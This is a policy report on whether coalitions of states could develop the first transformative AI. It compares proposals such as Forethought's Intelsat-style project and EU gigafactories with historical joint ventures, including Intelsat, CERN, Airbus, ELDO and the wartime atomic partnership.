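# Alliances and Coalitions of States as Developers of the First Transformative AI

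## What would it mean for an alliance to build the first transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the balance of power between states about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has done this yet. Private firms in the United States build the most capable models today, so one of them is the obvious candidate to build transformative AI. For some years, researchers, industry associations and a few political leaders have argued that a group of states should build it instead, pooling their money, chips and scientists. So far, joint projects on the scale of the leading firms have only been proposed.

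"Transformative" describes what an AI system changes, while two related terms describe what it can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Definitions of AGI differ. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that proposes a US-led project, requires the system to do the work both competently and more cheaply than human experts, and acknowledges that this is a higher bar than some people use. A companion paper, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, has no cost requirement and requires only performance equal to that of the most capable humans. A system that matched every expert but cost more to run than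 the experts' salaries would therefore be AGI only under the companion paper's definition.

Developers train a model by having computers process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its answers improve. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, measured in chips, chip-hours or FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out a difference that matters to any alliance: a supplier can withhold chips because they are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

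### What would count as first

A claim to have built the first transformative AI would be hard to settle, because "transformative" refers to a system's effects, which appear only after people use it. A coalition might finish training such a system before anyone else but release it after a rival releases its own, or a firm might keep its best model in-house for months. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when a system counts as AGI.

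Even among existing models, which one leads depends on the measure. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on an index that combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. On Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking in the week to 29 November, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. The Chinese technology site IT之家, which published that week's table in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), cautions that Arena measures users' preferences, not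 absolute ability.

The three measures disagree about which developer leads, but each puts a private American firm first. Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic fill the top ten of Arena's general leaderboard. The best Chinese model ranks 22nd there, although Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranks ninth on the separate leaderboard for web development. A coalition that wanted to be first would therefore have to overtake several closely matched American firms, and it would need an agreed way to show that it had.

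### Who counts as the developer

Governments already buy, subsidise and regulate AI without developing it. Four questions help distinguish an alliance that builds a system from one that only has a part in it: who pays, who holds the weights, who decides what to train, and who decides on release (who may use the model and on what terms).

Funding is the weakest of the four signs that an alliance is the developer. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, but Anthropic is still the developer of Claude. An alliance that provides money but doesn't hold the weights or control training or release is a customer or a patron. Holding the weights matters more than funding because it lets the alliance run and copy the model. Control over training lets it decide how large the system is, what it learns and which dangerous abilities its makers try to leave out, and control over release lets it decide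 who benefits.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the weights | Who decides what to train | Who decides on release | Is the alliance the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alliance buys access to a firm's model | The alliance, as one customer among many | The firm | The firm | The firm | No |
| A union grants compute to a company | The union in part, investors for the rest | The company | The company, within the terms of the grant | The company | No, unless the grant carries unusual conditions |
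| States own a laboratory | The states | The laboratory, on the states' behalf | The laboratory's managers, under state oversight | The states | Yes |
| An intergovernmental body hires firms to build | The body, with its members' money | The body or its members | The body | The body | Yes, if the firms keep no usable copy |

An alliance can buy access to AI, as NATO does when it purchases AI software from companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that a foreign supplier can degrade, restrict or end the service. Downloading a model whose maker publishes the weights removes part of that risk, but the maker still controls every decision about training, and the alliance has to accept a weaker model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the best model in the open-weight category, whose maker had not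 yet released the weights, scored 46, while the overall leader scored 58.

Grants of compute are harder to classify. Under InvestAI, which the European Commission announced in 2025, the EU would put €20 billion into four computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. The centres would be open to all companies, so the EU would pay for the machines and the companies would keep the models. A union of states could ask for more in return, such as a copy of the weights or a veto over release. With enough such conditions, a grant begins to resemble a contract to build, so the terms of the agreement matter more than its label in classifying it.

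CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, is a familiar model of state ownership. Many countries built and jointly manage its scientific instruments, which were too expensive for any one of them. Abecassis and colleagues outline something similar for AI, with a few core facilities, oversight by member states and day-to-day autonomy for the managers. The founding members would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. This design passes all four tests, but a project wholly owned by its member states could still depend on outsiders. The memo allows the project to begin on rented compute and warns that a foreign provider could cut it off or tamper with its models.

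Forethought's proposal is the clearest case of a body that hires firms. The project would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the technology allows, it would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them until two thirds of those members agreed. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or deploying a model, would need a two-thirds vote and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Most other decisions would need a simple majority, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Forethought does not list the choice of training runs among the major decisions. If a simple majority is enough for that choice, the United States could make it alone, and the alliance would meet three of the tests for being the developer while the United States would meet the fourth.

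Forethought's definition includes this case, since it requires only that several governments sponsor a project and "meaningfully" oversee it. A stricter definition, under which a coalition project is one that several governments fund and jointly direct, fits the word "developer" better.

### The routes

Five kinds of alliance come into question.

- The European Union has 27 member states, a common budget and an existing programme of AI computing centres.
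- Middle powers could act without the United States. These are states with large economies or key technologies, such as Germany, Japan or Canada, which Abecassis and colleagues call "AI bridge powers": strong in talent, data and infrastructure, but too small to sustain frontier development alone.
- NATO, a military alliance of 32 states, brings together the United States, Canada and most of the EU.
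- A US-led club is Forethought's choice. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, joined by four countries essential to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The model is Intelsat, the organisation through which states set up the first global network of communications satellites.
- A project of nearly all states would aim at worldwide membership. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) discuss an "International Monopoly" as one of three possible regimes for governing AI, beside non-proliferation and a system built on verification, and think it too soon to tell which is most feasible.

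The lists of members overlap heavily. Germany could belong to all five groups, but it could hardly commit its best researchers and its chip suppliers to all of them at once, so the groups compete to some extent for the same resources. The largest difference between them is whether the United States is a member.

### How the idea developed

One early call for a "CERN for AI" came from German industry in 2021, after OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown what large language models could do. Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association told The Decoder that Europe needed one. He worried about dependence on American models.

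In 2023 the discussion turned to the dangers of the technology and to global institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that international bodies may have an important role in ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. A proposal from the same year called for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) with the exclusive right to build the most advanced systems. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues listed a joint AI "megaproject" among a dozen policy options, while noting that they disagreed about which options were desirable.

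Brundage makes the fullest case for a safety-minded version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He proposes a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that would begin with secure chips and data centres, then work out how to keep AI safe, and only then push capabilities far beyond the human level. He argues that the coalition would bring together experts who now work for competitors, and that a large lead would let it slow down when safety required it. Brundage acknowledges that much remains open, including which countries would take part, what would induce companies to join, and whether the project would replace private development or run beside it. He thought the main obstacle to support was the lack of a detailed plan.

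Meanwhile, the CERN label had come to cover quite different projects. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the CERN-like element was shared computing centres for companies, rather than a joint model. Abecassis and colleagues returned to the idea of a joint model in November 2025, arguing mainly from sovereignty and presenting responsible development partly as a way to attract researchers. In January 2026, a Forethought note supplied the detail that Brundage had found lacking, with a draft treaty that covers shares, votes and founding members. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the bargain behind the treaty, in which other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs the rest. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and does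 not plan to continue this line of research.

Several papers in this literature share authors, so their agreement that a joint project deserves study comes partly from the same people repeating their view. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, is an author of the 2023 paper on institutions, the 2024 paper on compute and the 2025 blueprint. Brundage and the political scientist Robert Trager are also authors of the two earlier papers.

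### Who has the compute

Abecassis and colleagues begin their case by attributing about 75% of the world's AI compute to the United States, 15% to China and 5% to the EU. The first two figures trace back to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. In May 2025 it found that the United States contained about three quarters of the performance of the GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work as one system) in its data, and China 15%. The memo says that the United States "controls" its share, but Epoch measured where the clusters are located, and it notes that customers abroad can use many of them through cloud services.

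A bigger problem is that the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. A chart in the memo, based on Epoch's October 2025 data, shows capacity in H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed). It gives 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, more than the chart gives for the whole United States. Epoch AI puts the worldwide operating total at roughly 16 million. The EU's 5% is the least certain of the three figures, because the chart has no entry for the EU, and its "G7 minus US" category includes Japan, Canada and Britain but leaves out most EU members.

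Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts by owner instead, reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United States therefore predominates under both methods, but China's share differs by a factor of three between them, and Europe's remains poorly known.

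Governments own little of the computing power used for AI. The private share of computing power in Epoch AI's cluster data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so an alliance could not simply run a frontier project on machines its members already own. It could rent machines, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but the companies with the most computing power to rent out are American, and some of them are building their own frontier models.

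## What happened when states built strategic technology together before?

There is no joint AI project to study yet, so the evidence about how one would turn out comes from other technologies. The five closest precedents are the satellite organisation Intelsat, the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which tried to build a space rocket, and the joint work by the United States, Britain and Canada on the atomic bomb.

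Four of the five produced what their founders wanted. That is weak evidence about the odds of success, because people looking for precedents tend to pick famous projects, and plans that failed in negotiation leave little to study. The terms of each deal and the points at which partners fell out are more informative.

### Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite network alone but chose to have partners. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. In a report, Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a field in which the United States already led. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, which supplies these details, the government was also motivated by its expectation that the telephone company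 AT&T would otherwise build the network and run it as a monopoly. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic ran between the United States and Europe. The government wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from turning communist. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simple ground stations.

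The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, passed that August, made it US policy to build a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries". The act authorised a private, profit-making company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), which was formed in February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telecommunications carriers elected six of its fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. The president also supervised the company's dealings with foreign governments. The act allowed the United States to create further satellite systems if the national interest required them.

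Washington had no serious plan for the international side when it passed the act. Within a month it had decided to keep the United Nations and the developing countries out of the talks, because it expected them to insist on one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they settled for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted that Canada, Japan and Australia take part as a counterweight to the Europeans. The agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the act.

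Both sides understood these agreements as temporary. They expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position, so the Europeans accepted unfavourable terms in return for a promise of new negotiations. The United States wanted control early because the first decisions, above all the type of satellite, would shape later ones.

#### Money and votes

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the treaty, which lists nineteen prospective members and their quotas. Each member's quota set its share of costs and ownership and its number of votes. According to Forethought, the quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. These also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American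 estimate. The United States received 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%.

States that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and the existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61.0%, or 50.6%. Forethought gives the initial US share as 60.1%, which looks like a mistake, because 83% of that is 49.9%, below the 50.5% minimum that Forethought reports.

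| Group | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers reached the 17% cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Routine decisions needed only a simple majority, so Comsat, which cast the American votes, could carry them alone once there was a quorum, which required the presence of other members with at least 8.5 votes. A proposal on any of fourteen listed matters needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. These matters included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. All the other members together had 39 votes, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, so at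 least four votes had to come from Europe.

If the Europeans voted together, they could therefore block an important decision, though in some cases only temporarily. If the committee failed for sixty days to agree on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches for the first global system, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5, exactly the combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan.

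Once new members reached their cap of 17 votes, Canada, Australia and Japan would no longer have had 8.5 votes between them, and the United States could have passed even the most important decisions with the newcomers' votes and no European support. In practice, according to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The voting thresholds probably mattered mainly because members bargained knowing what would happen if talks failed.

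The founders estimated that the system would cost $200 million. No member had to contribute more than its share of that sum, and a forecast above $300 million would have triggered a special conference. The Americans did not need the other members' money, because Comsat raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's terms, from its own share offering.

Comsat managed the project and chose the contractors, but any contract above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. The treaty required Comsat and the committee to buy the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread the work among members, roughly in proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded contracts in the system without paying royalties. Launch technology was exempt, so the United States, which alone had the rockets, shared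 the satellites but kept its launch technology to itself.

#### From first satellite to privatisation

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, eight months after the agreements opened for signature. Comsat had contracted for the satellite before the agreements opened, so the work took somewhat longer than those dates suggest. Global coverage followed in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing but well after the agreements' target of late 1967.

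The promised renegotiation took longer than the original negotiation. Talks opened in February 1969, and the new agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971 (Dipublico, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, 1971). It took effect in February 1973, three years later than the founders had intended, and the interim terms that favoured the United States stayed in force until then. The new terms capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the country used the system, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat over a transition that ran until 1979, and set out a procedure for members to establish separate systems.

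Members used that freedom. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the United States' reason for supporting Intelsat, and the member states privatised it in 2001.

The main difference from AI is that satellite communications required some foreign consent, however far ahead the Americans were. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. But a company can sell an AI model abroad without building anything there. Ownership of the know-how was also different, because the US government had paid for much of the early satellite research, while private firms have developed the leading AI models.

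### CERN

CERN's founders wanted to catch up with the United States. By 1947 a new accelerator in California was producing discoveries, and around 1950 no single European country seemed willing to pay to keep pace. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) describes how scientists looking for large equipment met politicians looking for a visible sign of European unity. Atomic energy was awkward for both groups because it attracted public money but also secrecy. They chose high-energy particle physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to benefit the members' national programmes without involving their secrets.

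The planners began with very small sums. Italy, France and Belgium pledged about $10,000 in all for the first studies. In February 1952 eleven governments set up a provisional organisation, which was expected to need $200,000 to $250,000 over a year to eighteen months. The agreement received the minimum number of ratifications in less than three months, which Kowarski attributes to how little money was involved. The provisional organisation drew up designs for the machines and chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. Britain remained an observer throughout, though it took an active part towards the end. By early 1953 the estimate for the permanent laboratory's first seven years had reached 130 million Swiss francs, or roughly $30 million.

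Twelve states took part in the conference that approved CERN's founding treaty, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database. The treaty entered into force on 29 September 1954. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, members pay in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. Budgets need a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. A state can stay out of some programmes, and it then neither pays for them nor normally votes on them. The original text, published by the UK Foreign Office (1960), already required a two-thirds majority for additional programmes.

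CERN's planners reduced their technical risk by pursuing two machines. A conventional one would allow early experiments and hold the partnership together, while a second team tried to build the biggest accelerator in the world. The smaller machine started up in 1957 and the larger in 1959, three and five years after the treaty took effect. The larger one was the world's most powerful accelerator for a few months, and CERN is still running today.

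CERN also owed a good deal to the United States, the country it was trying to catch up with. Its large accelerator relied on strong focusing, a new way of keeping the particle beam narrow, which physicists at Brookhaven had just invented. One of the inventors openly encouraged the Europeans to build the machine. An AI coalition that started out behind could not count on such help from commercial rivals. CERN's convention also excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so it has never had to decide who may use a dangerous or very profitable product. This seriously limits the analogy with an AI coalition.

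### Airbus and ELDO

European states divided the work of building Airbus airliners and the Europa rocket among their national industries. Airbus became the world's largest maker of airliners, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit.

ELDO came first. Britain had cancelled its Blue Streak ballistic missile in 1960 and wanted another use for it. Under a 1962 convention, Blue Streak became the first stage of the Europa satellite launcher. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy took on the test satellites, Belgium and the Netherlands supplied guidance and communications equipment, and Australia provided the launch site. Britain paid the largest share at first, a little under two fifths.

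Each government placed the contracts for its own part and answered to its own parliament. ELDO's secretariat could coordinate the national teams but had little power to direct them. The British stage flew successfully in 1964, and most of the trouble came from the upper stages and the connections between parts made by different countries. By 1966 the estimated cost had more than doubled, and in 1968 Britain refused to pay more than it had already committed. Four attempts to reach orbit between 1968 and 1971 failed, and the members cancelled the launcher in 1973.

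Its successor, Ariane, had a different structure. France paid more than 60% of the development costs, and the French space agency managed the whole project. Ariane reached orbit on its first launch, in December 1979.

Airbus began because no European manufacturer was big enough to compete with Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a wide-body airliner, the A300. Britain withdrew in 1969, doubting that the aircraft would sell, and France and West Germany signed a new agreement that May. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on and built the wings at its own commercial risk. In December 1970 the French and German manufacturers formed Airbus Industrie, a partnership in which each held half, so neither could outvote the other. A Spanish firm joined in 1971 with about 4%, and British Aerospace bought 20% in 1979. Governments lent much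 of the development money, and the partners were to repay it from sales.

The A300 first flew in October 1972, less than three and a half years after the Franco-German agreement, and entered service in 1974. Like ELDO, Airbus gave each country its own large pieces to make. But it had one sales organisation and one final assembly line, in Toulouse, and it had to sell to airlines, so the parts had to fit together. It also bought what it could not make quickly. The first A300s had American engines, although Britain had hoped Rolls-Royce would supply them.

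The partnership became a single company in 2001, and in 2003, thirty-four years after the founding agreement, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The main difference from AI is pace. An airliner design can sell for decades, so governments had time to support a late entrant through years of poor sales. A leading AI model may hold its place for a few months, which is a problem for the "Airbus for AI" proposals some Europeans have made. With ELDO, the larger difference is who owned the know-how. Its members' governments had commissioned the missile technology and could assign it to a joint project, whereas most governments today have no comparable AI programme to contribute.

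### The atomic bomb

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb. The government accepted its advice within two months, making Britain the first state to decide to acquire the weapon, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, the British showed no enthusiasm. They believed they were ahead in the science, and Lord Cherwell, Prime Minister Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that however far he trusted a neighbour, he was averse to "putting myself completely at his mercy".

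A year later Britain was the one asking to collaborate. It lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. The minister in charge of the British programme called its early research "a dwindling asset", and American officials now saw little reason to let British scientists into their project.

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec on 19 August 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other, and required the other's consent before either used it against a third party or gave a third party information about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. The agreement gave the committee no voting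 rule and left it under the governments' control. The United States paid most of the cost. The first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945, twenty-three months after the agreement, although the American project was well under way when Britain joined.

The later quarrel stemmed from the agreement's terms. It promised full exchange of scientific research, but the partners would share knowledge of how to design, build and run large plants only under ad hoc arrangements, and only so far as this helped to finish the bomb quickly. Britain also accepted that the US president would decide its share of any commercial benefits after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill promised full collaboration after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, until they jointly agreed to end it (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Brown reports that Roosevelt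 never disclosed this promise to any member of his government, and it had no effect after he died.

#### How Britain lost access

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the US State Department's atomic energy adviser. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack.

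Prime Minister Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project on the understanding that it would share in the results. His cable of June 1946 referred back to Roosevelt's offer of 1941, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*. He also sought Canada's support, urging its prime minister to take a strong position on the wording, according to Acheson (1946) in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*.

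By then Congress was considering the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act. The bill originally offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but in February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the supporters of secrecy. The final act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946 according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data. Brown adds that the Quebec Agreement's clause on British consent still had to be disclosed to the congressional committee on atomic energy in 1947.

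Britain still had leverage through uranium ore. In July 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to split new uranium supplies equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947 to get that uranium. Under the January 1948 settlement it received most of the available ore, in return for exchanging information with Britain in nine fields, within the limits of American law. The settlement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. Arneson concedes that the United States was more restrictive with information than Britain would have liked.

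The exposure of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended any remaining hope of a joint programme. Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British project, had worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain had secretly begun its own weapons programme in January 1947, and it tested a bomb in October 1952. Lasting cooperation resumed only with an agreement in 1958, after the Soviet Sputnik launches had shaken American confidence.

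The atomic bomb differs from most uses of AI today mainly in its military value. It was a weapon from the start, and governments controlled the work, the staff and the secrets, so a single act of Congress could end the exchange with Britain. Advanced AI would have both military and commercial uses, and companies hold the know-how. A partner in an AI project can also keep more after the partnership ends. Britain left the bomb project with its scientists' experience but no plant. A state that held a copy of a model's weights, and enough chips, could keep running that model after a quarrel and would lose access only to the next one.

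### What carries over

| Project | Who paid | How the partners decided | From agreement to first result | How the arrangement ended | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Members by quota, 61% from the United States | Votes by quota, with a US veto and some allied consent on major matters | 8 months to a satellite, about 5 years to global coverage | New terms in 1973, privatisation in 2001 | The network needed foreign ground stations and frequencies |
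| CERN | Members, by national income | One vote each, two thirds for budgets | 3 years to a first accelerator, 5 to the main one | Still running | Open research with no military purpose |
| ELDO | Member states, Britain most at first | Each government ran its own part | No satellite in orbit after more than 9 years | Cancellation in 1973 | Governments controlled the technology |
| Airbus | Manufacturers, with repayable government loans | By shareholding, at first half each | About 3½ years to first flight | Single company from 2001 | Designs sell for decades |
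| Atomic bomb | Mostly the United States | Joint committee without a voting rule | 23 months to the first test | McMahon Act of 1946 | A secret weapon under government control |

The two quickest results in the table came from partnerships that joined work already under way in the United States. Partners that started their own project needed at least three years from a binding agreement to a first working machine. The CERN figure excludes two and a half years of planning under the provisional organisation. A coalition without a leading developer would probably face the slower timetable, although AI needs no launch site or accelerator tunnel, and the coalition could shorten the wait by renting computers.

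#### Whether the leader gained from sharing

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country can want partners. The United States committed to sharing before it consulted any allies, and none had pressed it to. It got the geostationary system it preferred, a veto while the interim terms lasted, and a network that kept a near-monopoly of international satellite traffic for over a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, appeared only in 1971 and stayed small. Forethought also credits Intelsat with spreading American influence in developing countries, but this claim is harder to establish because American films, trade and aid were spreading that influence too.

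Some of those gains depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. The United States needed other countries' ground stations and votes on frequencies, it was competing for prestige, and it could share satellites safely because it kept the rockets to itself. Forethought, whose plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" is based on this history, argues that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, especially for chips. If so, allies would have more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, which Forethought acknowledges could slow the talks.

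Britain's refusal to share in 1941 is a warning for whoever leads. By refusing, Britain lost the chance to negotiate while its research was still valuable to the Americans. It would have lost its lead anyway, since sharing would not have given it the steel or workers it lacked. The chance to negotiate was gone within a year, and AI developers overtake one another faster than that, so a leader in AI would have even less time.

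#### Handing out work by national contribution

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want contracts in return. ELDO is the standard example of the damage this can do, but Airbus also divided its work by country and succeeded. The outcomes differed because of who had authority over the whole rocket or aircraft and whether anyone outside the governments would reject a bad one. Ariane supports the point about authority, since European states kept sharing the contracts but put one agency in charge of the rocket. These are only three cases, and ELDO also suffered from rising costs and a founding member that lost interest.

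Training a large AI model is harder to divide among states than building an airliner. One team has to run the main computation and fix it when it goes wrong, and separate national versions of parts of the software would risk the kind of faults that ruined Europa. Data centres, the collection of training data, safety testing and commercial applications are easier to divide. For the core of the project, the Intelsat rule is the more promising model, because it used national quotas only to choose between bids that were about equally good.

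#### A partner shut out once the technology worked

Of the five projects, only the atomic partnership excluded a founding partner just after the technology was shown to work. In Intelsat, allies gained votes and a larger role in management as the system matured. Intelsat's public founding treaty required members to negotiate a permanent replacement and kept the old terms in force until they had one. The wartime atomic promises, by contrast, were secret and depended on two leaders, one of whom was dead and the other out of office before the war ended. Congress had never approved those promises and did not consider itself bound by them.

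Publicity and ratification are probably only part of the explanation. The bomb was far more dangerous to share than a telephone satellite, and even a published treaty might have met the same spy scandals and demands for secrecy. An AI coalition could begin like Intelsat, with a commercial product and a public agreement, and face a situation like that of 1946 as soon as its system showed serious military value. Britain's signed assurances brought it very little then, and the talks reopened in 1947 because of a uranium stockpile that the Americans needed.

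## How close is the European Union to building a frontier system?

The European Union has gone further in practice than the other four groups that could build transformative AI together. By early December 2026 it had a network of shared supercomputers, a consortium chosen to train a large open model, and a seven-country research laboratory that was still mostly a plan. It had not trained a frontier model, meaning one as capable as the best of its time, and its largest planned computing centres will probably open in 2028 or 2029.

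### What the EU can do, and who pays

The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power, and research is one such field. The EU may fund research projects alongside its member states and set up joint undertakings, which pool EU and national money for a single programme. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputing, has bought twelve supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and researchers, public bodies and companies across Europe can apply for time on them. The Council, where national ministers sit, adopted Regulation 2026/150 to extend EuroHPC's mandate to much larger centres called AI gigafactories.

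The EU seldom pays the full cost of a supercomputer. Its budget is only about 1% of its members' national income, so a government that wants to host a supercomputer normally has to cover much of the cost. This spreads the machines widely, which helps users in smaller countries. But a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections between them.

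Governments that want to move ahead of the others can form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). At least three member states must apply, and once the Commission approves the consortium, it can own equipment, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name. An assembly of the members makes the decisions. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions on activities partly funded by a centrally managed EU programme. The founders don't need the agreement of all 27 governments, and states that hesitate can join later. The French and Dutch governments favour this approach. In September 2026 they called cooperation "among willing countries" essential, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026).

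States can also coordinate their own spending. EU law restricts subsidies to companies, but the Commission can allow more for an "important project of common European interest". Nineteen states, coordinated by Germany, have designed one for AI. Eleven of them planned to begin submitting their subsidies to the Commission for approval in September 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. The project covers open foundation models, but Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata* describes its purpose as broader than building a European rival to the big American language models. It would connect computing centres, industrial data and specialised models for fields such as manufacturing, energy and health.

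Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU can fund defence research and buy computers, but it can't direct an intelligence service or decide how a member's army uses a model. This seldom matters for ordinary supercomputing, but it would matter for a model able to break into government networks, because the members would have to agree on who could use it, who could see the weights and which staff to clear. They could negotiate through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), but EU law would not settle these questions for them.

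### AI factories and gigafactories

An AI factory is a supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help outsiders use it. The EU has 19 of them in 16 member states. The Commission announced the last six in October 2025, with more than €500 million of joint EU and national investment. By then over €2.6 billion had gone into the programme, according to Inside IT's *EU baut sechs neue KI-Fabriken*. Thirteen "antennas" give researchers and companies elsewhere remote access, including some in Switzerland. New machines are still to come, including LUMI-AI in Finland, which will cost €387.8 million and should arrive in the second half of 2027, as Lilly reports in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (2026).

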